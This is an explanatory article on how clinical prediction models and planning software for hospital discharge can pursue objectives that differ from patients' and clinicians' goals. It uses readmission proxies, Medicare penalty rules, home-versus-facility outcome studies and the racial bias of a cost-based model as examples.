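# When clinical prediction models and clinicians pursue different goals: specifying, testing and overseeing the objective

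## How a predicted risk becomes a care plan

A clinical prediction model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a future event, such as a stroke, death or a return to hospital. Statisticians fit the formula to the records of past patients, whose outcomes they know, and hospitals apply it to new patients. Most hospitals in the United States now run such models inside their electronic record systems. A common target is readmission, an unplanned return to hospital as an inpatient, usually within 30 days of discharge. *Operational Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Targeted Intervention System Design in Healthcare* (Wong, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the American total for 2020 at about 3.85 million readmissions, at an average cost of $16,300 each. Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, cuts its payments to hospitals with too many readmissions by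 up to 3% of base inpatient payments.

Someone must still decide how to act on a predicted risk. To help with that decision, some hospitals add a planning system (a planner), software that uses a model's predictions to compare possible courses of care and recommend one. Every planner has an objective, the quantity its designers built it to maximize or minimize, which is often the predicted chance of readmission. Doctors and nurses choosing for the same patient usually also consider her quality of life, time at home, wishes, and coverage (what her insurance will pay for, for how long, and what it leaves her to pay). An objective mismatch is a difference between the planner's objective and the goals of the people it serves or advises, and it can lead to the wrong plan even when the model is perfectly accurate.

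In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" for a problem in programs that learn a model of their surroundings and then plan with it. They found in simulated control tasks that a model trained for accuracy did not always lead to good decisions. In one test, they adjusted a model so that its accuracy rose slightly while the reward from acting on it fell from 176 to 98. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, later applied the term to chatbots trained on human ratings.

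### From record to recommendation

The model uses the age, diagnoses, laboratory results and earlier admissions in the patient's record to calculate a predicted risk, the estimated chance of the outcome under usual care. The planner then lists the available plans and the results that the designers expect from each. It compares the plans using a utility function, a formula that scores each possible result by how much someone values it, and recommends the plan with the best score.

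*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) reduces this path to data, prediction and decision. It argues that medical machine learning has focused on getting from data to prediction and neglected the step from prediction to decision, which leads researchers to mistake good predictions for good decisions.

Choosing a care plan requires an objective for comparing the possible outcomes. Anyone can check a predicted 20% risk of returning to hospital by counting how many similar patients return, but those counts don't measure how bad a return is compared with a month away from home or a bill the patient cannot pay.

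The simplest comparison has only two plans, to act or to leave things alone, and the utility function shrinks to a threshold: act if the risk is above it. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a case with a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe complications. That figure is 95 if doctors miss a cancer, 15 if they find and treat it, and 5 if they operate on a tumour that turns out to be benign. Acting on a real cancer therefore brings a benefit of 95 − 15 = 80. For a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones, the threshold with the lowest expected harm is

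threshold = harm of a needless operation / (harm of a needless operation + benefit of a needed one) = 5 / (5 + 80) ≈ 6%.

A rule that minimises the number of wrong classifications puts the threshold at 31% in the same data, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. At 6%, doctors catch 98% of cancers but also flag 39% of the women without one, while at 31% they catch 88% and flag 15%. A woman with a predicted risk of 20% would have surgery under the 6% threshold but not under the 31% threshold. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the best threshold cannot come directly from the dataset. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance published in January 2024, advises researchers to choose the threshold in discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups, and warns that a single threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and every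 person.

Better predictive accuracy does not always lead to better decisions, as Liu (2026) notes in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on training models for the decisions they inform. An error in a predicted risk does harm only if it changes which plan ranks highest. A model can therefore become much more accurate for patients whose best plan was never in doubt without changing any recommendation. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) applies the general point to organ transplants and argues that current mechanisms for allocating lungs, livers and kidneys cannot guarantee better outcomes than random selection. This is a weaker claim than a finding that the mechanisms do as badly as chance.

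### Three published systems

Comparing care plans requires a number for each plan, but a risk score gives only one number per patient. Designers have derived the numbers for each plan in different ways and chosen different things to optimise.

An early example comes from a large hospital in Washington, D.C. Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, fitted a model to 793 hospital visits and tested it on 379 later ones. They joined its predictions to a cost-benefit rule for deciding who should get extra support after discharge. Write p for the patient's predicted risk, C for the cost of a readmission, c for the cost of the support programme and e for the share of readmissions it prevents. Without the programme the expected cost is pC. With it, the expected cost is c + p(1 − e)C. The programme pays for itself when

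p > c / (eC).

The average readmission in the study's data cost $13,679. The system minimises expected cost, so for a programme that costs $1,300 per patient and prevents 35% of readmissions, it selects patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above about 27%. Under those assumptions, the system would have prevented 18.2% of readmissions and saved 3.8% of their cost.

Offering the programme to every patient would have prevented 35% of readmissions, nearly twice as many, while raising total costs by 3.2%. Using the same predictions, a hospital that wanted the fewest readmissions would enrol everybody, while one that wanted the lowest total cost would enrol only patients above the threshold. Bayati and colleagues used the average past cost for C, but they note that a hospital may set C itself and may add a penalty for poor quality of care. If a hospital doubled C to reflect the harm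 to patients, the threshold would fall to just under 14%.

Accuracy still mattered a good deal once the objective was fixed. A common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Random guessing scores 0.5. The new model scored 0.66, against 0.59 for LACE, a simple score that staff can work out by hand. Using LACE instead reduced the savings from 3.8% to 0.5%. All these results were calculated from past records with an assumed programme effect, and the authors say that a randomised trial would be a more rigorous test.

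Choosing where a patient should go after hospital is harder than deciding whether to add a support programme. In *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about 1.2 million hospital stays of Medicare patients and tested it on roughly 400,000 more. The model predicts unplanned readmission or death, with an AUC of about 0.75 at 30 days, and estimates how that risk changes across six destinations. These range from home, to home with visiting nurses, to a skilled nursing facility (for short-term nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay), to other inpatient care. Clinicians tend to send sicker patients to more intensive settings, which makes those settings look worse than they are. Chang, Xia and colleagues therefore also modelled the clinicians' choice of destination and used it to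 adjust the estimates.

Chang and colleagues only estimate the risks and leave the user to compare them, but their stated purpose is to prevent readmission or death, and their outcomes don't include the patient's costs or days at home. Their model also assumes that a more intensive setting never raises the risk. A planner that minimised the estimated risk could therefore never rank home above a nursing facility for any patient, although the two could tie.

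In July 2026, Wong and colleagues published a design for hospitals that have too few staff to telephone every discharged patient with diabetes. The hospital ranks these patients by predicted risk and calls from the top of the list. The aim is to reduce the 30-day readmission rate as much as possible for a given number of calls. Wong and colleagues used 30,529 records from 130 American hospitals to simulate a call on the fifteenth day after discharge. In the simulation, calling everyone cut the readmission rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Calling the 10% of patients at highest risk achieved a quarter of that reduction, and calling the top 20% achieved about 40%.

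The simulation uses records from 1999 to 2008 and assumes that a successful call restarts the patient's risk as if she had just left hospital. The largest possible reduction ranged from nothing to 5.2 points, depending on how far back toward discharge a call was assumed to move the patient. The share of that reduction achieved by calling only the riskiest 10–20% of patients varied much less, staying at roughly 25% to 50% whenever the call had any effect. The simulation is therefore better evidence for this share than for the size of the total reduction.

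### One patient, two plans

In this invented case, an 82-year-old woman with heart failure is ready to leave hospital. She can go to a skilled nursing facility or go home with visiting nurses. A model produces these estimates for the next 30 days. The estimated days at home already account for the chance that she is readmitted.

| | Nursing facility | Home with visiting nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of readmission | 16% | 22% |
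| Expected days at home | 6 | 26 |
| Expected out-of-pocket cost | $900 | $100 |

A planner that minimises readmission recommends the facility, because the predicted risk is 16% there and 22% at home. It does not use the other two rows, days at home and cost. A clinician who also considers those may well choose home, which gives the patient 20 more days in her own house and saves $800, but leads to six more readmissions among every hundred women like her.

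This doesn't mean that home is the right answer. A woman who dreads another night in an emergency department might choose the facility given the same figures. The choice switches from home to the facility once avoiding a readmission is worth more to the patient than a certain number of days at home. The planner and the clinician agree on every fact in the table, so a more accurate model that confirmed all six numbers would not resolve their disagreement.

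### Three sources of disagreement

In practice, nobody sees the clinician's reasons this clearly. A hospital that reviews its records finds only that the planner recommended the facility and the patient went home. One possible explanation is that the planner and the clinician had different goals. If so, more data will not resolve the disagreement, and someone with the authority has to decide what goal the planner should pursue.

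The clinician may instead have had different information. Suppose the woman's daughter, a retired nurse, moved in last week, and nobody entered this in the record. Her real chance of readmission from home could then be well below 22%, and a clinician who cared only about avoiding readmission could still send her home. A model can also lack information about many patients. In the later group of patients that Bayati and colleagues studied, nearly half of the readmissions were to other hospitals, and the researchers had only sparse records for those patients. In other cases the clinician lacks information, because the record contains an old admission or a test result that the clinician has not read. The remedy is to get the missing information to the model or the clinician, depending on which lacks it.

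Alternatively, the model or the clinician may have misjudged the risk. The model may overstate how much a nursing facility protects patients, perhaps because its training data came from patients unlike this one. The clinician may be too optimistic about how frail people manage at home, based on a few who did well. Outcomes can help settle this kind of dispute, at least over many patients.

*Service Selection using Predictive Models and Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Laschet, Winands and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses home-care services to minimise a patient's predicted risk. Its predictive model, built from survey data on 4,683 American home-care patients, estimates the risk of urgent, unplanned care within 60 days, which the paper treats as re-hospitalisation. The planner searches combinations of 69 services, from walking canes to wound care, for the set with the lowest predicted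 risk. In a test on 100 patients, its plans had a predicted risk 11.89 percentage points lower on average than the plans the patients had received. For one high-risk patient, the predicted risk was 57.8% under the nurse's plan and 3.8% under the planner's.

The paper attributes the nurses' choices to their goals, saying they seemed to choose services that improved quality of life or that insurance covered. This is plausible, but it rests on reading the plans, and the paper reports no interviews with the nurses. Its high-risk case fits other explanations at least as well. The planner's first choice was special cutlery and cups, presumably for the patient's joint disease, although the data did not show whether the disease affected the hands. The nurse's plan included services coded as ostomy care, which suggests that the patient had a surgical opening in the abdomen. The patient's three listed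 diagnoses do not include such a condition, and the planner left the ostomy services out, but a nurse at the bedside would be very unlikely to miss it.

The predictions are also doubtful. The same model guided the search and scored the result, so nothing outside the model confirms the 3.8%. There are more than eight billion ways to choose eight services out of 69, and searching them for the lowest prediction will tend to select plans for which the model is too optimistic. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the same hazard, in which a policy tuned against a learned model can exploit the model's errors.

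The 54-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how much safety the nurse gave up. Even if every prediction were right, rating the nurse lower because of the gap could be omitted payoff bias, the error of judging human decisions by one outcome when the decision maker was also pursuing others.

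## Listing what a hospital discharge should achieve

The first step in specifying a planner is to list what each party wants from the discharge, because designers cannot weigh a goal that nobody has written down. They should do this before choosing a model, or they may end up setting goals to fit the available data. Since 2017, Singapore's public hospitals have used a model to find newly admitted patients who are likely to return several times within a year. Staff then decide, by clinical need, which of them to invite into a programme of home visits and telephone calls. Abisheganaden, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from the hospital to home community care program in Singapore*, judged the programme by the days in hospital it saved, between three and seven per patient over 180 days. They thought that changes in readmissions or emergency visits would also have been good measures,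 but the programme's dashboard did not include them.

For the 82-year-old woman with heart failure, a first draft of the list might look like this.

| Party | What they may want | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | To sleep in her own bed, breathe easily and avoid large bills | Home may carry a higher risk of readmission |
| Family | To know she is safe, and to keep their own jobs | Care at home depends on their unpaid work |
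| Clinician | A stable recovery, and a plan that is ready today | Home care takes longer to arrange |
| Hospital | A free bed and no readmission penalty | A facility may serve both aims against the patient's wishes |
| Insurer | A low total payment | The cheapest plan may shift work and risk to the family |

These entries are guesses. A real list has to come from the people in the left-hand column, and it should say how to tell whether a plan met each goal and whether the goal must be met in full or the person would trade some of it for another goal. For example, the woman may need a ground-floor bedroom but be willing to accept some extra risk of readmission for three more weeks at home.

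### Home or a nursing facility

*Patient Outcomes After Hospital Discharge to Home With Home Health Care* (Werner, Coe and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study of the choice between sending patients home with home health care and sending them to a skilled nursing facility (SNF). It used Medicare records of 17.2 million discharges between 2010 and 2016, all of patients aged 66 or over. About 39% of the patients went home with visits from a home health agency and 61% went to an SNF.

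To correct for hospitals' tendency to send sicker people to facilities, Werner and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a circumstance that influences which treatment a patient gets but should not otherwise affect the result. Theirs was whether the patient lived closer to a home health agency or to a nursing facility. Patients who lived closer to an agency were 3.6 percentage points more likely to go home. The effect of going home is then

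effect = difference in outcome between the two groups of patients / 0.036.

As a check, the researchers looked at people who fell ill far from where they lived. Distance from home should not affect where those patients go, and it had almost no effect.

The table gives the results as home minus facility, in percentage points or dollars, with 95% confidence intervals for the distance method.

| Outcome | Raw difference | Adjusted for recorded characteristics | Distance method |
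|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | −2.0 | −1.6 | +5.6 (0.8 to 10.3) |
| Death within 30 days | −4.6 | −4.0 | −2.0 (−4.5 to 0.5) |
| Improvement in daily function | +50.9 | +57.1 | −1.9 (−12.0 to 8.2) |
| Medicare payment for care after hospital | −$8,614 | −$8,145 | −$5,384 (−$6,932 to −$3,837) |
| Total Medicare payment over 60 days | −$9,013 | −$9,195 | −$4,514 (−$7,150 to −$1,879) |

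The paper's abstract misprints the intervals for death and total payment; these are the ones from its results.

With ordinary statistical adjustment, patients sent home appeared to do better on every outcome. With the distance method, they did worse on readmission, and there was no clear difference in death or function. A planner would therefore send these patients to a facility to minimise readmissions, but home to minimise Medicare's spending. Using a facility costs Medicare roughly $80,000 for each readmission avoided ($4,514 divided by 0.056), even after counting the savings from fewer readmissions. The data don't show whether a patient would think the exchange worthwhile.

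All of the excess readmissions among patients at home were for conditions where doctors differ about whether hospital care is necessary. For conditions that almost always require a hospital bed, the difference was −0.8 points and not statistically significant. Werner and colleagues suggest that facilities, which have staff day and night, catch problems early and treat some patients who would have been readmitted from home. Avoiding readmission this way is a real benefit, but these patients are still in a facility rather than at home.

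These estimates are less secure than a sample of 17 million discharges might suggest. An effect of 5.6 points implies that readmission differed by only about 0.2 points between the two groups of patients, because the method multiplies that difference by 28. It would also multiply any unnoticed difference in health between the groups by 28. The results apply only to borderline patients, whose destination depended on distance. The interval for function is too wide to rule out a sizeable advantage for either setting.

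Later studies agree only in part. Burke, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Postacute care outcomes in home health or skilled nursing facilities*, applied the distance method to 977,946 Medicare patients with dementia and found no differences in readmission or death between the two settings. Werner was also an author. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the team calls the outcomes equivalent, which is a stronger claim. Still, the study does not support sending seven in ten of these patients to a facility if the reason is to avoid readmission.

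*Estimating the impact of discharge to nursing home on readmission and mortality* (Kristiansson, Linder and colleagues, July 2026) compared 36,111 discharges to nursing homes in Sweden with the same number of matched discharges to home care. Over 30 days, the nursing-home patients returned to hospital at 0.77 times the rate of the home-care patients but died at 1.32 times the rate. By 90 days, the ratio for death was 1.54. Frailty, which the Swedish registries do not record, probably explains part of the excess deaths. The 30-day ratio for death ranged from about 1.3 to 2.0, depending on the method the researchers used.

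Kristiansson and colleagues offer two other explanations. Nursing homes may let dying people stay where they are, or they may fail to send people to hospital who need to go. A low readmission rate would be good news only in the first case. When the researchers counted readmission and death as a single outcome, the nursing-home group did slightly better at 30 days (a ratio of 0.94) and slightly worse at 90 days (1.05). The Swedish study does not directly test the American one, because its nursing-home group included long-term residents and Swedish home care relies mainly on helpers who are not nurses.

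Care at home also varies widely in intensity. *High-Intensity Home-Based Rehabilitation in a Medicare Accountable Care Organization* (2025) reports better function at lower cost than in a facility, but the patients who received this care may have differed from the others. *Association of Costs and Days at Home With Transfer Hospital in Home* is a small study of a programme that moved patients from the ward to hospital-level care at home. About 23% of patients returned to hospital within 30 days with or without the programme, but those in it spent 6.5 fewer days in nursing homes over the next 90 days.

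A randomised trial would remove much of the doubt that comes from how patients are selected for each setting. Veeva's trial listing *Skilled Nursing Facility at Home* describes one that assigns 650 patients in Massachusetts to care at home or in a facility. The trial's main outcome is again readmission and death within 30 days.

### What patients hope for

None of these studies asked patients what they wanted. Van der Kluit, Tent and colleagues (2022) did so in *Goal-based outcomes of hospitalisation of older adults*, a study of people aged 70 or over in a Dutch university hospital. Within the first four days of the stay, an interviewer asked each patient what they hoped to accomplish with it and wrote down up to five goals. Three months after discharge, the interviewer telephoned to ask how far the patient had achieved each goal. Patients also said how much they had benefited from the admission.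 For comparison, the researchers used changes on two standard questionnaires: the EQ-5D, which measures quality of life, and the Katz-15, which measures independence in daily tasks.

The researchers then correlated each measure with the patient's own sense of benefit, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.52 for achieving self-chosen goals, 0.00 for the change in quality of life since before the admission, 0.14 for the change in quality of life since the hospital stay, and −0.13 for the change in daily function. A negative correlation is expected for daily function because a higher Katz score means more dependence. Only the correlation for goals was statistically significant. These results show that the two questionnaires did not capture what patients felt they had gained. They do not show whether the questionnaires are related to the goals, because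 the study did not correlate them directly.

One reason is that the questionnaires cover other things. Ninety patients had goals that fitted none of the EQ-5D's five areas (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety). Of the 291 goals the researchers could classify, 60 were about controlling a disease, 44 about relieving symptoms, 44 about getting back to work or hobbies, and only 18 about staying alive. Some patients could not say whether they had reached goals such as a holiday, a lunch out or a visit to a sports club, because these were unavailable during the pandemic.

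The correlation of 0.52 is probably somewhat inflated, because both answers are a patient's own verdict on the same hospital stay and a cheerful person may rate both highly. Most patients' EQ-5D scores did not change, which limits how strongly they could correlate with anything. The study was small, with 165 patients in the main comparison, and it excluded people with cognitive impairment. It still gives a designer good reason not to assume that a standard score covers what a particular patient wants.

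### What the record leaves out

A planner can pursue a goal only if it has data on where patients stand, and hospital records hold little about how people were living before they fell ill. An intensive-care study shows how much this missing information can matter. In *Optimizing an existing prediction model for quality of life*, de Jonge, Wubben and colleagues (2022) tried to improve a model that predicts how a patient's quality of life will change in the year after intensive care. The existing model used five facts, including an EQ-5D score for the patient's life before admission. They added 71 features from the electronic record and bedside monitors, such as laboratory results, drugs and blood pressure, and tested ten kinds of model on 1,308 survivors.

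The additions hardly improved the model. The original model explained 54% of the variation in the outcome, and the best extended model explained 52%. The average error fell only from 0.128 to 0.125 on a scale where full health is 1. Quality of life before admission was by far the strongest predictor, and it came from a five-question questionnaire rather than the record.

That strength comes partly from how the outcome was calculated, as the later score minus the earlier one. The earlier score is therefore part of what the model predicts, and a patient who starts near the top of the scale has little room to improve. Most of the patients had also come in for planned surgery and stayed about a day, so there was less to learn from monitoring them than there would be in a long illness. Even so, a hospital that never asks the five questions cannot use the answers as a predictor or find out afterwards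 whether the patient's life got better or worse.

Other missing facts directly affect the choice between home and a facility. In *The Need to Realign Health System Processes for Patients*, an editorial on the Werner study, Mor (2019) argues that clinically similar patients probably differ in family support, living arrangements, the number of stairs and how strongly they insist on independence. A team at UCSF, the University of California's hospital system in San Francisco, added measures of neighbourhood deprivation, earlier outpatient visits and other structured data to the readmission model it was building, but the model's performance improved only slightly. The team now expects to find more in the free-text notes of social workers, therapists and case managers. These notes might supply some of the facts Mor lists, but they include a patient's wishes only if somebody asked and wrote down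 the answer.

### Three roles of coverage

Coverage appears on the list in three different ways, and a planner needs to treat each of them differently.

A patient's insurance can limit which discharge plans are possible. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, pays for a nursing facility only after a hospital stay of at least three days. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare's money, can waive that rule. *MedPAC Data Shows Lower SNF Use Among Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries*, from the nursing facility trade body AHCA/NCAL, gives preliminary figures that suggest they do. About 16% of facility stays under Medicare Advantage plans began without a transfer from hospital, compared with 4% under traditional Medicare.

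Some plans exist but have no regular payer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a patient who received free facility-level rehabilitation at home, but only through a clinical trial that the state's Medicaid programme funded. The trade body for the facilities that would lose such patients objects that the law requires these services to take place in an institution, and that a home cannot offer the same company and activities. Despite the trade body's interest in the matter, some patients would share its concern about company. *BRIDGE Act Would Cover More SNF at Home Programs* (Wolfson, 2026) describes a bill now before Congress that would have Medicare pay for such care at home in a five-year pilot. A planner should therefore leave out plans that nobody will pay for, but keep the coverage rule separate from its medical estimates so that staff can change the rule when the law changes.

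According to UCSF's account, the hospital had several programmes offering help after discharge to prevent readmissions, but eligibility depended on a patient's insurance or primary care doctor rather than their risk. The team proposed using its model to choose patients for more intensive support. The pilot would still include only patients of UCSF's accountable care organisation, a group of providers responsible for the total cost of its patients' care. It would therefore exclude people with different insurance, even if their predicted risk was higher.

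Coverage also determines what the patient pays. By statute, traditional Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days of a qualifying facility stay. From day 21 to day 100, the patient owes a daily charge equal to one-eighth of that year's hospital deductible, and after day 100 Medicare pays nothing. A patient who stays 24 days therefore owes four daily charges, unless other insurance covers them. Home health visits carry no copayment, but a relative may have to stop working to provide care at home. According to the Penn LDI post, unpaid carers already provide most of the care that older Americans receive, with substantial harm to their finances and well-being. Mor infers from the lack of a copayment that money does not explain why so many patients go to facilities, but this overlooks the burden on families.

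Finally, coverage gives institutions a financial interest in the choice. UCSF had paid readmission penalties in each of the previous eight years, recently about $1 million a year. Its team also valued each freed bed day at $2,937, because another patient could use the bed. It estimated that preventing 63 readmissions would free 403 bed days and bring in nearly $1.2 million a year. If Werner and colleagues are right that patients sent to nursing facilities are readmitted less often, readmission penalties give hospitals a financial reason to use those facilities. Accountable care organisations and other arrangements that make providers responsible for the total cost of care give hospitals a financial reason to send patients home.

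Private Medicare plans receive a largely fixed sum per member, so they gain from shorter and cheaper care, and some use algorithms to decide when to stop paying for a stay. It is unclear whether patients suffer as a result. Healthcare Dive describes a study of Ohio state retirees who were allowed to leave a private plan that had been compulsory. Under traditional Medicare they were more likely to go to costly rehabilitation hospitals, but readmissions and deaths within 30 days did not change. Home Health Line's *Study compares post-acute care results among MA, traditional Medicare patients* (2025) covers research on two million private-plan members, who spent 6.3 fewer days in nursing facilities and had slightly lower rates of readmission and death. But Home Health Line also reported an April 2026 study in which private-plan stroke patients referred to home health care had 18% higher mortality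 at 90 days. Private plans and traditional Medicare attract different people, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the insurer's incentive. They do show that the insurer can change where a patient goes, so past placements are a poor guide to what patients or clinicians wanted.

### Whose goals count at the bedside

A clinician may reject a planner's advice out of habit, for convenience or for the sake of the hospital's revenue, rather than to defend the patient's wider interests. Mor argues that American hospitals favour nursing facilities largely because the transfer is quick and familiar, while a discharge home means coordinating drugs, equipment and several visiting staff. Doctors who work only in hospitals are under pressure to free beds. There is some evidence that they send fewer patients home than primary care doctors who follow their own patients into hospital, perhaps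 because the primary care doctors know the family and the house. Fear of blame for a fall at home could also make clinicians favour nursing facilities, although Mor gives no evidence on liability.

Mor's editorial makes an argument about these motives but does not test it, and he declares fees from naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital for insurers, and from HCR ManorCare, a nursing-home operator. Still, patients' wishes alone do not easily explain the pattern he describes. Staff commonly decide whether a patient will go home or to a facility before offering a choice of facility or agency, and many patients defer to them. A designer who inferred the planner's objective from past discharges would therefore include the hospital's routines in it, along with whatever the patients wanted.

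Asking patients directly helps to separate the two. If a woman has said she wants to be back in her garden, and the clinician chooses a facility for the sake of her quality of life, someone can ask whether that idea of quality is hers or the clinician's. The Dutch interviews suggest that most older inpatients without cognitive impairment can name a goal in the first days of a stay, before the rush to discharge. Only four people dropped out of the first interview because they could not name one.

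The wording matters because a preference for one place may reflect a fear about the care available somewhere else. Mor cites interviews in which patients worried about being abandoned at home and having to manage their own treatment. A patient who chooses a facility for that reason might choose home if a nurse came every day. Asking what she hopes to be able to do, and what she most wants to avoid, lets the planner consider that option.

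Patients with dementia may need a relative to answer for them, and that relative may be the person who would have to provide the care. In that case, it helps to record the patient's known wishes separately from the relative's own needs. Even a clear answer from the patient does not mean that an insurer must pay for her preferred plan, or that she should get a scarce place in a support programme ahead of someone else.

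## Choosing the outcome the model predicts

Once the goals are written down, the designer needs an outcome that a model can learn to predict from past records. Those records contain few of the goals, but they contain every admission because hospitals bill for admissions. Designers therefore use a proxy outcome, a recorded outcome that stands in for the actual goal, and a planner built on the model will pursue the proxy.

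Readmission became a target in this way. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wanted to reduce avoidable returns to hospital. CMS's *2016 Measure Information About the 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmission Measure* (2017), which specifies a version for groups of doctors, acknowledges that some readmissions are unavoidable, while others may result from poor care or discharge planning. The measure counts both kinds, and an insurance claim shows that a patient came back but not whether the readmission was preventable.

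Before adopting a proxy, a designer should find out what it counts, what it leaves out and whose income depends on it. If a more direct measure of the goal exists, even for a sample of patients, the designer can also check whether patients with the same score do equally well on that measure. Researchers found a serious fault this way in software that American hospitals were already using.

### Cost as a proxy for medical need

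In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that chose patients for extra nursing and easier access to appointments. The programme was meant for people with the greatest medical need, but the model predicted the cost of each patient's care. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

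The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Although the model did not use race as an input, it scored Black patients too low for their level of need because its scores were based on predicted costs.

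In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient with undiagnosed conditions appears healthy.

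The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health cut this excess by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth, the software's owner, to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required health providers to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. That search alone would have missed the problem with this model, which was the outcome it predicted.

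Readmission could fail in the same way. A woman with no transport, or who fears the bill, may stay at home while her heart failure gets worse, and her record would then show a successful discharge.

### What counts as a 30-day readmission

*Frequently Asked Questions For Publicly Reported Outcome and Payment Measures*, a guide to Medicare's 2023 measures, defines a patient as readmitted if she has at least one unplanned inpatient stay, for any reason and at any short-term hospital, within 30 days of discharge. If a patient treated for a heart condition is readmitted for a broken wrist, that stay counts against the hospital that treated her heart, and a patient who returns three times within the 30 days counts the same as one who returns once.

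CMS leaves out planned returns so that hospitals are not penalized for scheduling care. It always treats transplants, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation as planned. Any other return is planned only if the patient comes in for a scheduled procedure and has no acute illness or complication. In *An Opportunity to Improve Medicare's Planned Readmissions Measure* (2017), which covers 131 hospitals, only 1,252 of 16,116 returns (about 8%) counted as planned under these rules. If the first return is planned, CMS also leaves out any later emergency return in the same 30 days, because the planned stay may have caused it.

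The 30-day cut-off is a convention. *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?*, a review of the evidence, explains that a short window misses some readmissions related to the original illness, while a long one picks up unrelated ones. It recommends setting the window separately for each disease. A hospital building its own planner can do this, though Medicare will still judge it on 30-day readmissions.

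Emergency department visits and observation stays don't count as readmissions. In an observation stay, the patient may spend a night or two in a hospital bed while doctors decide whether to admit her, but Medicare classes the care as outpatient. The patient usually owes 20% of the bill, and the time does not count toward the three-day inpatient stay Medicare requires before it covers a nursing facility. Two patients could spend the same two nights on the same ward, but only the one the hospital formally admitted would count as a readmission.

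### Deaths outside hospital

The CMS specification excludes patients who die during the original stay, since they cannot be readmitted. It has no explicit exclusion for patients who die later at home, but it does exclude anyone without 30 days of continuous enrolment after discharge. Read literally, that rule might also exclude patients who die within those 30 days.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) followed CMS's method and stated its exclusion rule more clearly. They excluded only patients who were "alive but without at least 30 days of postdischarge follow-up". A patient who died at home on day 10 therefore stayed in the calculation and counted as not readmitted.

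Consider two invented hospitals that each discharge 1,000 heart failure patients of the same age and health.

| Within 30 days of discharge | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 220 | 200 |
| Died after readmission | 30 | 30 |
| Died without returning | 50 | 90 |
| **Readmission rate** | **22%** | **20%** |
| **Death rate** | **8%** | **12%** |

Southside has the better readmission rate, although 40 more of its patients died. Medicare's risk adjustment would not correct this, because it compares each hospital's readmissions with the number expected for patients of that age and health, and the expected number is the same for both hospitals. Some of Southside's advantage may come from the deaths, since a patient who dies at home on day 10 cannot be readmitted on day 20.

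A planner trained to minimise readmission has the same flaw and could select a plan under which more people die at home. In the Swedish comparison of nursing homes with home care, the nursing-home group had fewer returns but more deaths, which shows that the two outcomes can move in opposite directions.

Some modellers handle death separately. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients* treats death within 30 days as a competing event, one that makes readmission impossible, and also reports the death rate. This makes the estimate of readmission risk more accurate, but a planner whose only objective is to lower that risk would still not count death as a bad result.

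### The readmissions penalty programme

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program ties Medicare payments to the measure. Congress created it in 2010, and the first penalties took effect in October 2012. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, it covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements. CMS divides each hospital's readmissions by the number it would expect from an average hospital with similar patients. If a hospital has excess readmissions, CMS cuts its base payments by up to 3% for all traditional Medicare patients, including those with other conditions.

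CMS compares hospitals with each other, so many will always pay penalties, however much they all improve. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* reports that two-thirds of American hospitals faced penalties in 2014–2015, totalling $428 million. Hospitals with many poor patients were more likely to pay. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has therefore compared each hospital with others that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. RISE's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals* reports that, from fiscal year 2027, the calculation includes patients in private Medicare plans.

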